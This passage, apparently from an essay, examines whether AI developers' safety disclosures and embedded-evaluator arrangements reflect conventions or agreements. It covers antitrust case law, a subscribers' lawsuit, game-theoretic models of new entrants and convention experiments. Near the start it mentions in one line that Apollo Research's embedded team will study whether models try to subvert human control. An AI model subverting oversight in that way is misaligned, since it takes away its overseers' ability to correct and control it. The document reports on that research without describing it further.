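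Comparing the terms also gives mixed results. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent at OpenAI, where a team will study whether models try to subvert human control.

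| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Anthropic promised permanent access for evaluators | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with pre-approved staff |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
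| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's other arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. One safety researcher told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it hopes to help establish them.

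OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise closely but followed its practice only loosely, and a firm that wanted only to match its rival would probably have copied more of the practice. The closest resemblance is the evaluators' right to talk about what the company made them leave out, which may well come from the evaluators themselves. Apollo calls this right essential, and METR has its own transparency policy and works with both companies. When the same few organisations negotiate with every developer, their standard terms can spread from firm to firm without any developer copying another.

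Evaluators also had reasons for embedding that were unrelated to rivalry between developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Any developer that accepted this would have a reason to let evaluators in early, whatever its competitors did. Sceptics give a less flattering account of developers' independent interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed industry rules and a slower pace.

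Three kinds of evidence would help settle the question. OpenAI's internal records might show whether it was already planning to embed evaluators before September 12. Google, Meta and xAI signed the same Accord, so if the Accord is the cause, they should set up programmes too, on terms largely independent of Anthropic's. It would be good evidence of a convention if Anthropic stopped hosting METR's team and OpenAI then let its own arrangements lapse, with the Accord still in force and no new incidents to explain the change.

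Rivalry also limits what embedded evaluators can reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early result of the new access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. OpenAI can easily see that Anthropic has let evaluators in, and can match that, but it can only rely on METR's word for how much Anthropic showed them.

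## When does the law treat a shared practice as an agreement?

When two AI developers make nearly the same promise on the same day, outsiders can't easily tell whether one copied the other or the two privately agreed. Judges have faced this problem for more than a century, because competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less but mostly tolerates rivals who behave alike. In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that the firms agreed and that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade. An explicit agreement to publish system cards would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

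### Acting alike and agreeing

In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore asked the major film distributors for first showings, and all of them refused. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Each distributor had its own reason to prefer the downtown cinemas, which drew bigger audiences, and the Court said that parallel behaviour doesn't by itself establish agreement.

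*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to bring. Consumers alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted the head of one company as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but "that doesn't make it right", which sounds like acceptance of a norm. The Court still threw the case out, because former monopolies had obvious reasons of their own to stay in their territories. It held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct plus a bare claim of conspiracy isn't enough.

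Legal scholars have argued over whether this is too lenient. Donald Turner wrote in 1962 that firms in a market with few sellers can't help taking account of one another, and that no judge could sensibly order them to stop. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a firm that raises its price in the hope that others will follow is making an offer, which its rivals accept by following. Courts have mostly sided with Turner. Posner, by then a judge, accepted in a 2015 opinion on text-message prices that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid tacit collusion.

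Rivals can form an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as addressees on every letter. He demanded that they require cinemas showing their films after the first run to charge at least 25 cents and not show them in double bills. The distributors largely complied, though nobody proved that they had discussed the demands among themselves. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement, and added that it was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and took part. A distributor that imposed the terms alone would have lost business, but all of them could gain by acting together. Each could also see from the list of addressees that the others had been sent the same demand, which is part of what common knowledge requires.

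Lawyers call evidence that goes beyond parallel conduct "plus factors". One is that a firm did something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same. This factor can make a convention look like an agreement, since a firm that keeps a convention often does what it wouldn't do alone. Courts therefore usually look for something more, such as messages, meetings or a sudden change that independent decisions can't explain.

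European Union law has a separate category, the concerted practice. In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice defined it as coordination that stops short of a proper agreement but in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, but they must not have direct or indirect contact that removes their uncertainty about what the others will do next. In 1993 the same court considered wood-pulp producers that had announced nearly identical prices to their customers at nearly the same time. It ruled that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains it, and found that the structure of the market did. EU law therefore requires less commitment between firms than American law does, but copying alone doesn't violate either. If Perth's petrol retailers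 only watched one another's prices, they would have a decent defence under both.

### The philosophers' agreements and the law's

Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each intend to keep their prices high, on the understanding that the other intends to as well. Harman would call this an agreement in intentions, but an American court would probably find no agreement. Lewis would not call it an agreement either, but it fits the looser definition of a convention.

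The law can also find an agreement where Harman finds none. If a firm joins a price-fixing ring already planning to cheat, it isn't a party to an agreement in Harman's sense, because it doesn't intend to do its part. But according to the Justice Department manual quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the agreement itself is the offence in a criminal case, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anybody carried it out.

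Gilbert's joint commitment is the closest philosophical match to *Interstate Circuit*, since it requires that the parties openly express their readiness to commit and that this is common knowledge. But Gilbert wants to explain why the parties owe it to one another to do their part, whereas a court that finds a price-fixing agreement will forbid them to carry it out. A court's finding on whether there was an agreement therefore doesn't show whether a developer owes its rivals anything.

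### Publishing, inviting and delaying

The easiest case is when each developer publishes its own evaluations. If each decides independently to publish, there is no agreement, even if it does so only because the others do. If a court did infer an agreement, the plaintiff would still have to show that it harmed competition, and more test results generally help customers choose between products.

An agreement to restrict output is different because it leaves customers with less. American courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal "per se", usually without hearing any justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks joint safety testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most such efforts would probably survive under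 the rule of reason.

Some disclosure can still raise legal problems. Rivals that tell one another their release dates or pricing plans can more easily stop competing, and a developer that tests a competitor's unreleased model might infer commercially sensitive facts. An agreement to limit how much firms publish would also be suspect, since it would stop them from competing on openness. If developers agreed that nobody may release a model until it passes a common test, they would be agreeing about output as well as disclosure.

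The case is harder when a firm says publicly that it will act if others do. In a 2026 essay on AI systems that design their successors, the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In game theory, this is a conditional strategy. One company's announcement can't be an agreement, but if rivals responded by pausing, a plaintiff could cite *Interstate Circuit* to argue that the essay was an invitation.

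A company can face legal action for inviting a rival to collude even if the rival never accepts. On a 2004 earnings call, the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, described a plan to stop fighting its only major rival on price if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a broader law against unfair competition, treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. What the speaker proposes matters a great deal, though. A developer that says "We will publish our biology results if you publish yours" is also making a conditional offer, but it is inviting rivals to give customers more.

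A joint delay is the riskiest case. Felstead compares four versions of a pause designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on a kind of model after one developer finds that it has a dangerous ability.

| Form of pause | Link between rivals | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | None | Little |
| Developers contract with one another to pause | Explicit agreement | Considerable, with possible per se treatment |
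| Each contracts with the same auditor, and one firm's failed test stops the others | Separate contracts that work together | Easier to defend, but still like a joint limit on output |
| A law requires the pause | None needed | None |

The third row is relevant to METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Spreading testing terms from one to the other is fairly harmless. But if METR's bad report on one developer's model obliged the other to delay a release, METR's role would be closer to that of the cinema manager in *Interstate Circuit*.

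Felstead points out that the commitments, verification and penalties for defecting that would make a pause hold would also prove the agreement in court. Firms also can't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, because they fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers can't promise that it would.

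### The subscribers' lawsuit

The question reached a court in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei published the essay that proposed pacing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction, and hope to represent other subscribers.

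The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret meetings. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In its account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other leaders' replies were the acceptance, and the confirmation was a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

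The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, so they are making the same distinction as in *Theatre Enterprises*. Their theory is much like Posner's, but stronger because the companies' leaders did speak. It is weak because agreeing that the industry ought to slow down isn't the same as promising to slow down if the others do. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* received precise terms and then imposed them, whereas Amodei's essay was a call for coordination, some forms of which he said would need government support. American law also generally protects competitors that lobby the government together, and the plaintiffs don't object to that. Lehane's remark helps them more because it is evidence of contact, but several weeks of work on safety could have covered testing without addressing the pace of development.

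By early December 2026 there was no reported ruling on whether the complaint describes an agreement. The White House Accord doesn't settle that question either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Agreeing on those subjects carries fairly little antitrust risk, but the president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies had no immunity even though officials knew about their scheme and tacitly approved of it.

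### The waiver debate

In the essay, Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least allow them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The complaint cites Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as a sign of intent.

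Both chief executives could be right if Altman meant testing and Amodei meant limits on the pace of progress. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The response in Washington was mixed. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had tried to attach an exemption to a defence bill. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies seeking an exemption much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations, one that would cover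 a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies could trade competition for safety, they would soon trade it for other goals. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if competitors coordinated explicitly without clear rules. The Chamber published selected answers without names or totals, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common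 each view was.

Felstead's 2025 paper considers three kinds of reform:

- Congress could expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which puts joint research under the rule of reason and lets participants that notify the government limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes limits on output, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, last a limited time and are open to review.
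- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would cover information about the risks of frontier models.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

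The old guidelines offered safe zones to collaborators that held at most 20% of a market or whose research had at least three independent competitors. If the leading AI developers all worked together, they would probably qualify for neither. Guidance is quicker than legislation, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it couldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing.

### Does the law reward silence?

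Whether developers have an explicit agreement matters legally when they slow down. A developer that delays a model because it expects its rivals to do the same is fairly safe if it has told them nothing, but much less safe if it has promised them anything. Even public statements now carry some legal risk, since the subscribers based their case on them.

The law gives developers much less reason to avoid explicit agreements about disclosure. The research act even favours such agreements, because its rule-of-reason protection covers people who make or perform a *contract* for a joint venture, as well as bodies that set standards. It would probably protect two firms that sign a contract to develop a biology test together, but not two that start using the same test without an agreement. Developers could therefore agree on common definitions for their benchmarks at fairly low legal risk, and antitrust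 law is a weak reason for not doing so.

Fear of a lawsuit can still deter companies from lawful conduct. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones. That is a guess, since both firms also had trade secrets to protect. But fear hasn't prevented all explicit agreements. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information.

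Legal risk also affects how companies describe what they do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) repeatedly calls Anthropic's new steps voluntary and unilateral. The essay also describes a way to influence rivals without any contact between companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A practice could plausibly spread this way without agreement, though a rival that copies it to hire better staff is partly acting on independent interest.

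Developers may be accurate when they call their policies "voluntary and unilateral", but their lawyers would recommend those words even if they weren't. Developers that had reached an implicit agreement would have good reason to present it as a set of separate policies, so their public documents are weak evidence that no agreement exists.

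## Does a convention survive when new firms enter?

By 2026, the market included AI companies that had no part in any understanding the older developers had reached. A practice that five firms follow because each expects the others to follow it may not last once there are eight or ten.

A firm that enters after a practice has formed can read the older firms' system cards, but they have no past releases from which to predict what the entrant will publish. The entrant may also gain more from not disclosing. An established developer that sells to hospitals and banks has a reputation to protect, whereas a start-up has less to lose and fewer staff to spare for testing. Incumbents also have no good way to punish an entrant that doesn't disclose. When there are only two firms, each can respond by withholding its own disclosures, but in a field of eight, an incumbent that did this to punish one entrant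 would also punish the other six firms.

### How many silent entrants does it take?

In the two-developer example with a penalty r for being the only one to stay silent, a firm did best to report if it thought its rival had at least a 1/r chance of reporting. With more firms, suppose each firm's payoff is the average of what it would get against each rival separately. A firm then does best to report if at least a share 1/r of its rivals report.

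Suppose five incumbents all report and every entrant stays silent. Each incumbent then has four reporting rivals, however many entrants arrive. If r is 1.5, the threshold is 2/3, and an incumbent's payoffs are as follows.

| Silent entrants | Share of an incumbent's rivals that report | Payoff from reporting | Payoff from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/4 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
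| 2 | 4/6 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 1.71 | 1.86 |

Two silent entrants leave each incumbent exactly at the threshold, and a third pushes them below it, so the practice breaks down. Once one incumbent stops reporting, each of the others sees only three of its seven rivals reporting and has even more reason to stop. If r is 3, the threshold is 1/3. Eight silent entrants then leave the incumbents at the threshold (4/12), and a ninth pushes them below it (4/13).

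If the first entrant had the same payoffs as the incumbents, it would find five rivals reporting and would get 3 by joining them and 2.5 by staying silent. So if it stays silent, either its payoffs differ, perhaps because its customers penalise silence by less than 1, or it doesn't expect the incumbents to keep reporting. Incumbents can correct a mistaken expectation by showing the entrant their record, but the record won't help if the entrant gains more from silence.

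A reporting convention can survive the entry of some firms that don't report if enough other entrants do. With a threshold of 2/3, an incumbent keeps reporting as long as at least two-thirds of its rivals do. If the field kept growing, the convention would last only if about two-thirds of entrants also reported.

The calculation gives every firm equal weight, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that rivals count in proportion to their market share. If the five incumbents have 18% of the market each and three silent entrants share the other 10%, reporting firms make up 88% of each incumbent's competition, and the practice is safe. If a single silent entrant takes 40% and leaves the incumbents 12% each, the figure falls to 55%, so one entrant has the same effect as three did under equal weighting. Market share may also be the wrong measure, because a bank that would never consider a certain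 model won't ask its supplier to match that model's disclosures, or excuse the supplier because that model has none.

### Showing newcomers the history

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested whether a good practice that everyone wants to keep can survive as a group grows. In each round, players chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking, and their earnings depended on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. If everyone chose 7, each earned 90 cents. Choosing 1 guaranteed a gain of 30 cents, but a player who chose 7 lost 30 cents if anyone else chose 1. In earlier studies of this game, 86% of pairs had settled on 7 by the fifth round, but no group of six or more had.

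Five of Weber's groups started with all 12 players, and in every one the lowest choice fell to 1. Another twelve groups started as pairs and grew to 12, almost always by one person at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these, newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, newcomers had waited in a different room and knew nothing of the earlier rounds.

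All three groups with uninformed newcomers had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight players. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached their full size of 12 players, and two more stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds at that size. The other four had fallen to 1 by their fourth round at full size. So history helped but didn't guarantee success. The sample is small, and the differences were not statistically significant at the usual level when Weber counted each group as one observation.

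One group seemed to learn that its lowest choice fell by 1 whenever somebody joined, and several members began lowering their own choices in advance. Incumbent developers could make the same mistake if they came to expect every new competitor to bring standards down.

In a separate experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide how fast each group grew. All four managers expanded their groups too fast at first, and the lowest choice dropped. Two of them started again with slower growth and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest choices were 6 and 7. AI development has no such manager to control the rate at which companies start training models.

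AI entrants are in some ways better placed than Weber's. They can learn the history from older developers' public cards, and one silent firm doesn't ruin disclosure for everyone the way one low choice ruins a round of this game. But all of Weber's players earned most when everyone chose 7, so the experiment applies to entrants that are unsure what others will do, and hardly at all to those that gain from silence. A later experiment, *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players of a similar game leave or merge groups. Large, successful groups formed in most communities, and players who were doubtful at first changed their minds. Developers can't regroup in this way, because they can't choose who else sells AI models.

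### Stubborn minorities

A silent entrant that never changes its policy resembles what convention researchers call a committed minority. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members each typed a name for a face in a picture, gaining money if the names matched and losing it if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different one.

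In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

The payoffs favoured neither name, so a player who knew everyone's habits should have switched only when more than half the group used the new one. A quarter was enough because players judged by their recent partners. Someone who met several confederates in a row would switch, adding to the number of people using the new name. Developers that judge the state of a practice from the last few releases could likewise abandon it before the silent firms reach the threshold in the calculation above. A few firms that publish regardless of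 what the others do can also lead others to publish in the same way.

Centola and colleagues don't expect the critical share to be 25% everywhere. Their model predicts a larger share when people remember more past interactions, and a slightly larger one when they are biased towards the established convention. The model also leaves out emotional attachment to a practice. Developers probably have a weaker incentive to match each other than the experiment's participants did, because a developer isn't fined each time it meets a rival with a different policy.

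*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a similar test on language models, in which the critical share varied much more. Each population consisted of 24 or 48 copies of one model, which scored points by naming the same letter as a randomly chosen partner. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent out of 48) with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Some letters were more likely than others to become the convention, and these also took more committed agents to overturn. Copies of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less likely of two letters even without any committed agents.

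These models date from 2023 and 2024, and copies of a chatbot naming letters are a poor proxy for companies. But the result fits the calculation, in which the convention could survive eight silent entrants when incumbents had a large penalty for silence, but only two when the penalty was small. The number of outsiders a convention can withstand depends heavily on how well it suits those who follow it.

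### Entrants and cartels

Economists have studied entry more closely in cartels, where firms agree to keep prices high. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed case studies of 19 industries. New competitors were the main cause of disruption in just over a third of the episodes. Cheating by members, which economic theory has emphasised, ended fewer than one in ten. In three larger collections of international cartels, entry played a part in between 13% and 26% of the breakdowns. None of these is a random sample, since cartels hide and some collections contain only those that prosecutors caught.

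Adding firms makes collusion harder, even if nothing else changes. Suppose n firms split a monopoly's profit equally, and a firm that cheats can take all of it for one period before the cartel collapses for good. A firm then gains nothing by cheating only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.80 for five firms and about 0.88 for eight.

Cartels have fought entrants, admitted them, or asked governments for help. British shipping cartels sometimes started a price war, typically halving prices for three months on the newcomer's routes, and sometimes let the newcomer in. They were more likely to accept a firm whose owners had high social status. Potash producers sought export tariffs, and citric acid makers sought protection against cheap imports. American salt producers repeatedly tried to form cartels in the nineteenth century, with some help from state regulators, but each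 one collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy to start making salt.

Punishment doesn't seem to hold cartels together well. Levenstein and Suslow (2011) report in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, while those with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to. Retaliation may partly be a symptom of instability, since members of a stable cartel have little reason to retaliate. Cartels can also survive changes in membership. A thesis by Havell finds that cartels that firms joined and left more often had a lower risk of breakdown.

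Entry probably threatens disclosure less than it threatens a cartel. A cartel's high prices attract competitors, who can profit at once by undercutting them, but long system cards give no one a similar reason to start an AI company. A closer parallel is a government protecting incumbents with a tariff, because a disclosure law can burden entrants more than incumbents that already publish. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. However, an entrant can satisfy a disclosure law by disclosing, and it has no similar way to satisfy a tariff.

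### What the newer developers publish

The most systematic comparison of AI companies is an annual index that researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced since 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses how much computing power it used for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024, and includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. The two years aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't show that entrants lowered the standard.

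Of the 100 indicators in the rewritten test, 55 are new, 36 are modified, merged or split versions of old ones, and 9 are unchanged. Many indicators are stricter than before. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

The companies scored also changed, with 14 in 2024, 13 in 2025 and only nine in both editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists low scores for the four new ones: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and the image company Midjourney. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

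The sources of information also differed. In 2024 every scored company had prepared its own report. In 2025 only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to prepare one, and the researchers compiled the other reports from public documents. Anthropic was among the companies that sent nothing, so newcomers weren't the only ones to decline.

Comparing companies within the 2025 edition avoids most of these problems. The table shows the share of points that each of seven developers earned in four areas.

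| Developer and model | Risks | Safeguards built into the model | Monitoring after release | Basic facts about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 60% | 80% | 57% | 25% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 60% | 80% | 71% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 20% | 40% | 43% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20% | 0% | 29% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

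DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed the size and design of their models, which OpenAI and Google kept secret, but said little or nothing about danger, where OpenAI did fairly well. Like Meta, both Chinese companies released these models as open weights, so anyone could download and run them. They seem to have followed a different practice, closer to that of academic and open-source software, where developers publish the software itself and explain how it works. The two practices are compatible, since IBM got full marks for both risks and basic facts. But a new firm can enter the field already following a different convention from the incumbents'.

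A developer's age explains less than one might expect. Google, one of the oldest, scored no better on risks than DeepSeek. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results with it, and one of the four was AI21 Labs, a small Israeli company. Scores also fell among companies the researchers had assessed before. The largest declines were at Meta, whose total halved, and Mistral, whose total fell by more than two-thirds. The stricter test may explain part of this, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they disclosed a year earlier.

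All these scores describe models from the first half of 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect. By late 2026, publishing some sort of model card had spread well beyond the firms that began it. Free Systems' collection of model cards includes Grok 4.6 from xAI and three of Meta's Muse models, all from August and September 2026. It also includes two models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Alibaba is absent, though the collection isn't exhaustive. Inclusion also doesn't show that a company tested its model for safety, because a card can be entirely about capability.

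The incumbents kept publishing cards after the entrants stayed silent in 2025. The same collection has cards for nine OpenAI models released between April 2025 and September 2026, and for seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026. If the practice had been as fragile as in the example with a penalty of 1.5, three silent entrants should have ended it. Perhaps the penalty for silence is larger, or the older developers don't count a cheap Chinese model as competition they have to match. They may also have had independent reasons to publish, and since January 2026 the law has required much of it. The practice's survival is therefore weak evidence that a convention sustained it.

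### Who can make an entrant conform?

Business customers are one possibility. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to other businesses scored well above the rest, and the top three all came from this group. The gap was widest on data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, where they averaged about five times as many points as the others. This may reflect corporate buyers' worries, such as being sued over copyrighted training data, but it doesn't show that they ask about biological weapons. Some companies see serving businesses as a reason to disclose less, and one declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for such a firm.

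American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is a more direct test of what customers want. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covered a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which named Airbnb and DoorDash among the adopters. It attributed the models' appeal to low cost, easy customisation and good performance. Weak disclosure about risk evidently did not stop these companies from adopting the models.

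Buyers may still value disclosure. A cheap, poorly documented model can sell well even if buyers penalise the poor documentation, as long as the discount is bigger than the penalty. To measure the penalty, one would have to compare the model's sales with those of an equally cheap and capable model that has a thorough model card. Open weights also partly replace a card, because a company can test the model on its own tasks before relying on it, and can run it without sending data to the developer.

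But companies test for the problems that would hurt them. A travel company will check whether a model gives its customers wrong prices, but it has little commercial reason to test whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. If most buyers are like this, the penalty r that kept reporting stable in the example may be fairly large for reliability but close to zero for catastrophic risk, and customers would do little to enforce disclosure of the dangers that matter most to everyone else.

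Outside evaluators can fill some of this gap. They need a closed developer's permission to test a model before release, but they can download an open-weight model and publish what they find without permission. The entrant therefore gains less by staying silent, though the tests come after release, when nobody can recall the copies already in use. Evaluators can also embarrass companies into disclosing more. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies' replies raised the final scores by almost ten points on average. This pressure depends on a company caring about its ranking. The five Frontier Model Forum members that the researchers scored all landed in the middle, and the researchers suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

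Entrants also hire people from older firms, who bring their habits with them. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, has model cards in the Free Systems collection for both of its Inkling models. Like Weber's informed newcomers, its founders already knew the incumbents' practice. But one company is weak evidence, and by July 2026, when the models came out, a new developer could have learned to write a card by reading other developers' cards.

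The law applies even to entrants that don't care what customers or colleagues think, but it doesn't affect them all equally. California's duties fall mainly on large developers, so a small one may have a few years before they apply. A company abroad that only posts its weights online has less to fear from an American regulator than one with offices and paying customers in the state. The law's effect on entrants also depends on whether it requires public disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. A regulator may learn just as much that way, but future entrants would see less of what the incumbents do, which would make them more like the newcomers whom Weber kept in another room.

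## Does a convention survive when staff turn over?

Even if no new firm entered the field, the people who make decisions at the existing firms would change, and a convention depends on their expectations. The executive who expected a rival to publish may leave before the next release, and so may the engineer who knew why a certain test was in the system card.

Hume considered a similar problem about governments in *Of the Original Contract*. If one generation vanished all at once and another took its place, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, the new generation could choose its own government without regard to what its ancestors had done. But people are born and die every hour, so no generation can start afresh. Hume therefore thought that stability required newcomers to conform to the constitution they found and roughly follow their fathers' example.

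This overlap makes it harder to base a practice on consent. Hume objected that a contract among the founders could bind later generations only if fathers could consent for their most distant descendants. An implicit agreement among AI executives has the same weakness. On Harman's account, it lasts only while the parties intend to keep it, so it ends when they leave unless their successors form the same intentions. A signed contract, by contrast, still binds the company after its executives change.

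Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. A new executive who chooses to join a developer after reading its safety framework is in much the same position. But she is accepting her employer's policy, and may never have heard of any understanding with its rivals.

Overlap between old and new staff makes it easier for a convention to continue, because a newcomer only has to find that other people conform and expect her to do the same. She doesn't have to agree to anything. If a developer replaces one member of a ten-person team, nine people still remember what the team and its rivals did last time. If the whole team resigns, or the company disbands it, the developer is closer to Hume's silkworms, whose generations don't overlap.

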